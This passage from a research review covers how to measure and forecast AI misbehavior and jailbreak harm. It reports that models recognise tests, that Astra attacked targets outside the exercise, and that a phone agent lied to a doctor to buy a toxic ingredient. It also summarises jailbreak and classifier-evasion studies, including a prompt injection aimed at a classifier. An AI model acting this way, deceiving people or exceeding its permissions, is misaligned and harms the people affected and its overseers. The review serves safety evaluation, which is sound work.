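They point out that simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this subset favors simulation, because assuming no change must be off by at least that factor in each of them. In the nine categories that changed less, simulation had the smaller error in only three. A developer doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into.

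Predicted and actual rates have a correlation of 0.91 (on a log scale, over all three releases), but almost any sensible forecast would produce a high correlation because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates. To be useful, the method has to predict how rates change between models, and its results on this for GPT-5.4 are mixed.

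Under the same scoring, simulation did better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory, because they corrected the data after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before release did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13).

### Sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because users send different conversations to the new model, which changes f(x), or because the simulation doesn't reproduce production conditions, which distorts p(x). Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Since these come from the right distribution, any gap between that result and the production rate must come from the simulated conditions. The effect of the change in conversations is the difference between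 GPT-5.4's results on these conversations and its results on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had matched production perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating responses with different software from the kind used in production. They say they have since fixed this. The finding is fairly encouraging, because a developer can control its own software but not what its users ask.

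Changes in use are still a problem. In the median category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than between successive models. Users were not necessarily the cause, because OpenAI sometimes changed the system prompt during a deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks. This may not help when a release gives users new tools, because old conversations contain no examples of people using them.

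Errors by the grader are harder to detect. The same grader labels the simulated and real responses, so if it makes the same mistakes on both, the forecast will match the measured rate even if both are wrong. A false positive rate of 0.01% would add 10 incidents per 100,000 responses, almost as many as the total measured for non-violent wrongdoing. The forecasts are therefore best understood as predictions of the grader's labels.

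A simulation can also reveal misbehavior that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that an automated review of a simulated deployment would have found it before release, though the test covered only this one fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses, and their review of production traffic found none. This assumes that the review detects anything that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

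OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations. Forecasting such a rare failure would require tail methods such as those described earlier, or oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it.

### Cues that reveal a test

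Another advantage of real conversations is that they contain fewer signs of a test. These signs are part of the input and can push the model toward or away from a behavior. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its elicitation probability will be lower in the test than in use.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, labeled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of traditional coding, mathematics and alignment tests. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of production responses, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in the two groups of alignment tests that Williams and colleagues examined. These results are a good reason not to assume that the rate of a behavior in an obvious test will hold in production, although they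 don't measure how much signs of being tested changed the model's behavior.

Realistic simulations are harder to build for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues used another model to write the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. When the simulating model lacked these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

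OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports using the same method on a newer model, in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of those from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but awareness that the models never put into words could still have affected the results.

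### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, in which people got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with the models' production rates in 19 categories.

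The forecasts were rough but useful, typically falling within a factor of about three of the production rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For GPT-5.1, tests using WildChat also revealed calculator hacking at close to its production rate, although the original conversations predate that behavior by more than a year. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

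Outside researchers usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The largest loss was in detecting concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know whether the model had doubts it didn't share.

WildChat was a much weaker predictor of failures connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors in the six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 times across eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. But these categories were also significantly worse on a measure that accounts for small counts. The obvious reason is that the sampled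 conversations contain little of the long, tool-based work in which these failures usually arise. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from different companies by collecting responses from 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts and having GPT-5.4 judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations designed to bring out serious misbehavior, such as deception or resistance to oversight. For the 11 models in both sets, the rankings were almost identical (Spearman's rho = 0.973), with 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

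The agreement is surprising because one method uses ordinary, rather dated chats and the other uses elaborate scenarios that rarely arise. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that also holds in high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults such as invented facts, excessive compliance or poor instruction following, in which case both methods mostly measure general quality. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence that WildChat can predict serious misbehavior.

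Comparing WildChat with Petri's scores for serious behaviors alone could help separate these explanations. General progress may also account for some of the agreement, since newer models tend to score better on both measures. Sheahan and Carroll note that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with another judge and found almost no change, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. Even if the rankings matched perfectly, we still wouldn't know how often the behaviors occur.

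### Rates from stress tests

A stress test puts a model in situations chosen because they are likely to cause failure. It can show that a failure is possible in those situations and roughly how probable it is, but not how often those situations will arise after release.

The two kinds of test differed greatly in how much GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol. For the stress test, OpenAI selected some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark, planted a tempting way to cheat and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the simulation of ordinary coding work, serious misbehavior was rare for both models, and Astra's rate was about half of Sol's. These results are compatible because the tests measured different behaviors, but the fall to zero in the stress test would be a very poor estimate of the improvement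 in everyday use.

The zero also did not mean that Astra would respect limits in other difficult situations. In a different set of simulated hacking challenges, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs, so the clearer wording divided the odds by about 34. That is a strong push, but to turn it into a forecast, a developer would need to know how often Astra will face such a task after release and how often the instructions will be unclear.

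Stress tests remain necessary for failures that are too rare to appear in a simulation but too harmful to ignore. When a stress test finds an input with a 90% elicitation probability, the developer still has to estimate how often that input will arise. Past traffic can provide a reasonable estimate for accidents and ordinary requests, but a much poorer one for deliberate misuse, because people trying to cause harm can repeat and share whatever works.

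## From a successful prompt to real misuse

A jailbreak succeeds in a test when the model gives an answer that a judge counts as harmful. For a jailbreak to cause harm outside the test, someone must want to cause that harm and use a prompt that works. The answer must get past any safeguards outside the model, such as filters and account bans, and it must be correct and useful. Finally, the person must act on it. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, describe similar steps and argue that safety tests have largely neglected the last one, in which the user acts on the answer.

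If N people try to cause a particular harm with a model's help, then

expected harmful acts = N × P(model complies) × P(safeguards let the answer through) × P(answer is useful) × P(person carries it out),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. An ASR estimates only the first probability, although a strict judge may also check part of the answer's usefulness.

Suppose 1,000 people try and the four probabilities are 50%, 10%, 40% and 1%. The expected number of harmful acts is then 0.2. A jailbreak that made the model comply every time would double this to 0.4. If half of the people with a useful answer carried it out, instead of 1%, the same jailbreak would raise the expected number from 10 to 20. The jailbreak raises the ASR by the same amount in both cases, but adds 0.2 expected harmful acts in the first and 10 in the second.

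A higher ASR may also matter little because people can try again. Someone with a 20% chance of success per attempt has about a 99% chance of succeeding within 20 independent attempts. Doubling the chance per attempt to 40% is a fairly strong push, with an odds ratio of 2.7, but it raises the chance of succeeding within 20 attempts by only about one percentage point.

### What people try in real conversations

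In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) looked for jailbreaks in 2.2 million conversations from public chat collections and hacking events. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automated classifier rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if it rated the model's side as toxic too. By this definition, about 5% of the conversations were attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

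Creo and colleagues then compared attempts with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Differences were negligible in 33 of the 36 comparisons between types of conversation and small in the other three. They conclude that, in practice, users can't get far beyond the complexity of normal conversation.

This study suggests that most people who send toxic messages to a chatbot don't use elaborate prompts, at least with the models of 2024 and earlier, but it is weak evidence about the prompts that serious misusers choose. Its definition of toxicity doesn't depend on intent, so it includes insults and crude jokes but misses a polite request for help with a weapon. Measurements of toxicity are also uncertain. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the public chat collection described earlier, applied two toxicity classifiers to the same user messages. One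 flagged 8.12% and the other 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. Complexity is also different from strength, since a short prompt can push a model hard.

People who set out to break a model use recognizable techniques more often. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the adversarial dialogues used impersonation or a fictional scenario. Success rates ranged from 9.4% to 17.2% across families of techniques, and some participants succeeded by simply asking. But the organizers had invited these people to attack the model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how people with harmful plans behave.

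### Answers that comply but do not help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic. Its developers had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent. They therefore proposed a score that depends on the quality of the answer:

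score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise. A judge rates the answer from 0 to 1 on how specific it is and, separately, on how convincing it is. A vague and unconvincing answer scores close to zero even if the model did not refuse.

Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested on three models scored poorly, usually well below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. But using the best jailbreak for each request gave average scores of 0.95 to 0.99. The weakness of most jailbreaks therefore does little to stop an attacker who can try many of them.

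The answers are poor partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. To isolate this effect, Souly and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to a model without safety training and to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o, since refusal was not an issue in either case. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

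Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless math and biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. Their measure is

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

where the accuracy after the jailbreak includes only questions that the model answered. Jailbreaks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Giving the model many examples of compliance cost little accuracy, while attacks that substantially rewrote the instructions reduced accuracy on math by up to 92%.

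The tax can reverse a ranking of jailbreaks by ASR. Suppose a model's original accuracy is 90%. A jailbreak that gets an answer 95% of the time with a tax of 90% yields correct answers to about 9% of questions, while one that gets an answer 50% of the time with no tax yields correct answers to 45%.

Jailbreaks reduce performance much less in more capable models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 28 jailbreaks on every model, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguised the text with a cipher, and Haiku often failed because it could not decode the question.

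Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that required the least. In a preliminary experiment on an AI agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. But an attacker can choose a jailbreak that causes almost no loss. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks degrading the model's answers when they argue that it is safe to release. That seems right for knowledge questions and prudent for longer tasks.

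A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model doesn't have. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested, without jailbreaks, what models know about crime. They took facts about drugs, weapons and financial fraud from manuals and underground forums, and used them to write questions for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. In open-ended answers, the models mentioned only 17% to 28% of the expected key terms. They judged true-or-false statements correctly 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

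Yan and colleagues nonetheless argue that the models have considerable latent knowledge. They asked each multiple-choice question three times, with the four options in a different order each time. The models chose correctly all three times on about half of the questions, and at least once on 82% to 84%. But random guessing would be right at least once on 58%, so the higher figure overstates what the models know.

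The models were better at planning. On harmless tasks designed to have the same structure as a crime, another model scored their plans at about 0.85 out of 1 for completeness. This suggests they could help organize a crime for someone who already had the facts, even if they could not supply those facts. The result is dated, since newer models probably know more.

Yan and colleagues also found that judges often failed to detect missing facts. They replaced all the real information in harmful answers but kept the malicious tone. In 15 of 20 combinations of judging instructions and model, the judge still classified more than half of these answers as successful jailbreaks. An attack can therefore have a high ASR even when the answers it produces would be useless to a criminal.

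### Safeguards outside the model

Besides training its models to refuse, Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, limits who has access, and monitors use afterward. A test of the model alone doesn't measure these other safeguards.

Zhu and colleagues tested one such layer, Anthropic's deployed classifier. They applied their jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology prompts on three Claude models and counted how often the classifier failed to block the exchange. The table compares this failure rate with the loss of accuracy on the science questions.

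| Jailbreak | Not blocked by the classifier | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack | 92% to 100% | Under 5% |
| A prompt injection aimed at the classifier | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Near 0% | Varies |

For most of these jailbreaks, doubling the rate at which the model complied would have made almost no difference, because the classifier would have blocked nearly all of the additional answers. The automated attack is a serious exception, since it got past the classifier without making the model much less capable.

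These results don't quite show that the attack produced useful harmful answers. A refusal or harmless answer that the classifier let through would also count as not blocked, and the accuracy figures come from different questions. The experiment also doesn't show whether monitoring would have caught the attacker later. But a developer shouldn't assume that an attack strong enough to get past a classifier will ruin the answer.

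Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't face a provider's classifiers, monitoring or account bans. The same ASR can therefore imply very different risks on an open model and a hosted one.

### Carrying out the answer

Chen and colleagues propose a metric that includes the difficulty of acting on an answer:

expected harm = severity × P(execution | model's response).

They assume that people are less likely to carry out harmful instructions when doing so is more difficult, where difficulty covers expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles. They do not observe how often people carry the instructions out. A language model rates difficulty and severity on short numerical scales, and human annotators checked the difficulty ratings.

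Using these ratings, Chen and colleagues found that models refuse most reliably when a request would be hard to carry out. Among requests of severity 3, for example, an open model from OpenAI complied with 34.4% of those rated easiest to carry out and none of those rated hardest. They call this inverse risk calibration, because at a given severity the easier requests are more likely to lead to harm.

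They also rated prompts flagged as unsafe in two large collections of real conversations. The average cost rating was 1.35 in one and 1.13 in the other, while the average for prompts in four common safety benchmarks was about 1.5 times as high. Benchmarks therefore seem to contain too many requests that few people could act on, and an average ASR over them may be a poor guide to everyday misuse.

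The finding is less troubling for the most severe requests. The model complied with no more than 10% of those at the two highest severity levels, at any cost. A model may also be right to refuse difficult requests strongly, because a person who lacks expertise may gain the most from its help with them. If severity is multiplied in as a score from 1 to 5, a catastrophe counts only five times as much as a minor harm, which is far too little.

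AI agents can carry out part of a harmful plan for the user. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five agents that operate a phone by reading the screen, tapping and typing. They gave the agents 50 harmful tasks on real phones, using plain instructions and no jailbreak. The tasks included fraud, harassment and manipulating reviews.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Tasks refused |
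|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 14% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78% | 20% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 76% |

The average completion rate was 68.8%. A jailbreak would have added little for four of these agents, because the plain request usually worked. The strength of a jailbreak matters more for GPT-5.4, which refused most of the tasks, but the experiment didn't test any jailbreaks.

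When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl directly whether instructions were harmful, it identified 68.8% of the harmful ones, but it refused none of them when given them as agent tasks. It was also faster than a person, averaging 58 seconds per task compared with 78. If an agent does the work, the effort of carrying out a plan becomes less of an obstacle.

Sun and colleagues conclude that phone agents may already be good enough for large-scale automated misuse. Their experiment only partly supports this. A human reviewer approved every step and stopped final actions such as sending an abusive comment, so a completed task usually did no harm. Tasks that called for repeated actions, such as mass reporting, counted as complete after two actions, so the tests could not show whether an app would detect and ban an account that did the same thing hundreds of times. The definition of misuse was also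 broad, covering anything that violated one of six laws and regulations. Some categories, such as promoting views against marriage and childbearing, would not count as misuse in many countries.

Some agents went further in individual cases. According to Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for an ingredient of a highly toxic substance. This shows that an agent can complete a dangerous purchase, but the buyer would still have had to make and use the substance.

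### Misuse that companies have detected

AI companies publish accounts of the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. According to CyberScoop, one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes eight cases, mostly scams and covert influence operations.

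The cases show that a model is often only one tool among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different models at different stages. The 2025 report of the same name found threat actors adding AI to their existing workflows. For instance, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia tried to use AI to work more efficiently and without errors.

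Much of this work may not require a strong jailbreak. A request to correct or translate a message looks the same whether it comes from a scammer or a shop assistant, so a plain request may be enough. For more suspicious requests, such as help breaking into a network, a false claim to be a security tester might work. These are inferences from the kinds of work involved, and it is still unclear how many recorded misusers relied on strong jailbreaks, false pretexts or plain requests.

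Companies can report only the misuse they detect, so even a complete count of the prompts in these cases would not settle the question. For example, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it had found them through its own automated safeguards and investigations. The published case studies are even more selective, since Anthropic (2025) describes its threat intelligence team's work as finding and deeply investigating sophisticated cases.

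This selection could make jailbreaks look more or less common than they are. Suppose 1,000 misusers rely on clumsy jailbreaks and another 1,000 on believable pretexts. If a company detects half of the first group and 5% of the second, 91% of its recorded cases will involve jailbreaks. But if the best jailbreaks also hide the misuse from the company's classifiers, its records could understate how common jailbreaks are.

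The same problem affects comparisons between models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one case in the company's September 2026 report involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. Better safeguards could explain why there were no other cases, but so could more limited access or a failure to detect them.

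None of these studies and company reports correlates the measured pressure of prompts with actual misuse. To do so, a provider could measure the odds ratio of many prompts on its own model and count how often people used each one for harm. It would need to search a random sample of conversations as well as the accounts it had banned. It would also have to adjust for popularity, because people may share a prompt widely for reasons other than its strength. Without such a study, a higher odds ratio is not evidence that a prompt causes more misuse. The forecasts of ordinary misbehavior described earlier don't provide that evidence either.

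### Harms for which one success may be enough

The strongest prompts can matter a lot even if nobody knows how often people use them. The total damage from a scam depends on how many messages work, but a single successful attack with a biological weapon or on critical infrastructure could be catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as one certain death, so a very low frequency alone is not reassuring.

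In such cases, a low success rate provides little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The developer needs to know what the best available attack can achieve, and an average over many jailbreaks would be misleading.

Anthropic takes this into account in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. None of these factors is an ASR. A single sufficiently severe output, such as a critical and previously unknown flaw in widely used software, can also justify a higher rating, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

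The draft also explains why the same answer can be dangerous at one time and harmless at another. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe when no one else could find the flaw. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model complies in both cases, but only the earlier answer gives attackers something new.

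One success is enough only if the attacker can recognize it. An attacker can often test a piece of code and discard the attempts that fail. Testing instructions for a biological weapon is slower and harder, so a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones may be of little use without expert knowledge. A jailbreak scores lower for capability gain on Anthropic's scale when an attacker would need such knowledge to choose between its outputs. Worst-case strength is most worrying where the possible harm is extreme and the attacker can easily check the answers.

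## How to report a measurement of pressure

An odds ratio is hard to interpret, and impossible to check, unless the tester reports how they obtained it. Published evaluations often leave this out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from AI benchmarks of all kinds, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Some of the missing settings may appear in papers outside the collection. For 94 of the 181 metrics that more than one organization had reported, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold, and without the settings a reader can't tell why.

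Safety benchmarks have a related problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) reduce their results mainly or entirely to pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Nearly all the benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty in some way, but they typically give a single figure without a confidence interval. A yes-or-no outcome can be suitable, and the definition of elicitation probability uses one. But a pass rate alone gives a rude joke the same weight as instructions for a weapon, and without a confidence interval it makes a result from 50 prompts look as exact as one from 5,000.

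### What to include, and why

A reader needs at least the following:

- The target behavior, with a rule for borderline answers. Counting partial answers as successes can double a rate.
- The baseline input. The same prompt can exert a strong pressure against one baseline and almost none against another.
- The exact model version, the date of the test and the settings, including the system prompt, temperature, sampler, length limit and reasoning level. Each of these can change the distribution of answers, and a provider may update a model without changing its name.
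- Where the prompts came from, how many versions the tester tried, and how they chose the final ones. Choosing prompts because they worked and then measuring them on the same data is circular analysis, which inflates the result.
- The number of attempts per prompt and the rule for stopping. More attempts raise an ASR@N even if the prompt exerts no pressure.
- The aggregation rule. If 90 requests in one category succeed 10% of the time and 10 requests in another succeed 50% of the time, the average is 14% across requests but 30% across categories.
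- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, with its error rates under each condition. Judge errors can shrink, create or reverse a difference between two inputs.
- The rate under each input, the odds ratio and a 95% confidence interval. The rates show how many extra cases to expect, the odds ratio shows how strong the push is, and the interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate.

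*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state for some items whether they met a condition, even if the answer is no. This rule is useful for revealing gaps, since a tester who never checked the judge against human labels would have to say so instead of leaving the item out.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend recording failed calls, retries and answers that the judge couldn't interpret. If a judge guided the search for an attack, they would prefer that a different judge score the final result, because the search may have found prompts that score well with the first judge without producing useful help. It is best to save the outcome of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their critique because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

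### When the behavior never appears

Suppose the baseline succeeds in none of 100 independent runs and the input under study succeeds in 20 of 100. The raw counts give an infinite odds ratio, but the baseline's true rate could still be about 3%, which would make the ratio about 8. The true ratio could be somewhat lower still, because the 20% is also an estimate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. Zero harmful answers to 520 independent prompts give an upper limit of 0.57%. To compare two possible rates, p₁ and p₀, the tester divides the probability of a clean result under one by its probability under the other:

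likelihood ratio = [ (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) ]ⁿ.

A test of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely to produce no failures if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Finding no failures is therefore fairly strong evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

If an attack fails to elicit a behavior, the result also means little when the same attack would have failed on any model. Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the same procedure is run on a model known to have the capability, and its success rate there is reported. Kaur also warns against counting adaptive attempts as separate trials. If an expert makes 100 attempts, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, they count as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different expert or random seed.

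### Many answers to the same prompt

Ten answers to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations, because answers to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

effective sample size = number of answers ÷ design effect.

Here m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the within-prompt correlation. ρ is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all answers to the same prompt get the same verdict. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. If 10% of them show the behavior, the 95% interval runs from about 5.6% to 14.4%, whereas treating the answers as independent would give 8.1% to 11.9%.

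In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258. With 20 answers per prompt, the study's 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the gap was much larger, and treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

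More answers per prompt can't fully solve this, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 prompts are equivalent to at most 200 independent observations, however many answers each one gets, while 1,000 unrelated prompts with one answer each provide 1,000. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 400 texts, a correlation of 0.1 and a rate of 90%, where the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points if the texts come in groups of 10 and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50. Repeated answers are still necessary for estimating ASR@N or the spread between prompts, but a tester who wants the average push should usually add prompts instead. The new prompts should be substantially different from each other, since versions of one template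 are correlated too.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated ratings from a judge. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item in one benchmark ten times, but the ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Asking the same judge again therefore does little to correct its mistakes.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the standard exact interval for a proportion, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A simple alternative is to bootstrap whole prompts, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does. Given 100 prompts, the software draws 100 at random, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each one, and recalculates the result. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling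 single answers instead of whole prompts made some intervals about a third too narrow. Methods that correct for clustering are less reliable with few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

A comparison of two inputs is more precise if both use the same requests, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. *Who Gets Named* gave every model the same prompts, so applying the design effect to comparisons between models would have widened intervals that should have become narrower. A tester measuring pressure should therefore keep the answers from both conditions together when resampling a request. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which dates from 1959, gives an odds ratio that compares the conditions within each request. If every request has the same number of attempts under both conditions, it is

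odds ratio = sum of (aᵢ × dᵢ) ÷ sum of (bᵢ × cᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the successes and failures on request i with the input under study, and cᵢ and dᵢ are the successes and failures with the baseline.

The tester also needs to count successes and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its answers was harmful, the share of harmful answers could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. That share is more relevant to users than the share of prompts, because users receive answers, but nobody can calculate it exactly from the card.

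### Running the conditions together

Two results can also differ because the tester obtained them at different times. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained several versions of Qwen3-32B and measured how often each one chose murder or data theft in simulated scenarios. In one comparison, an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points fell to 0.2 points when they measured the conditions together. The rate for the original model, with no extra training, ranged from about 40% to 46% between batches.

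They don't identify the cause of this drift, and we can't tell from one case how common it is. But when the rate is near 40%, a gap of 0.083 would be an odds ratio of about 1.4, so drift of this size could easily be mistaken for a modest push.

The best precaution is to run both inputs in the same session, in random order, and have one judge grade all the answers. When this is impossible, de la Fuente and Conmy measure the original model again in every batch, and combine batches only if its rate is consistent with its earlier rates. They also replaced a judge that had reported about twice as many murders as there were, because the size of the error depended on which version it was grading. If a call to the judge fails, their software gives no overall rate, since counting a missing verdict as harmless would make the model look safer than it is.

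### How typical the best setting is

Many attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report only the best one. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting.

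Suppose a tester tries three settings on ten requests. The first succeeds on requests 1 to 6, the second on requests 5 to 8, and the third on requests 1 and 9. The success rates are 60%, 40% and 20%, with a mean of 40%, so VSM is (60 − 40)/60, or about 0.33. All three settings fail only on request 10, so Union Coverage is 90%. Reporting only the best rate, 60%, would overstate how well a typical setting works and understate how many requests are vulnerable to at least one setting.

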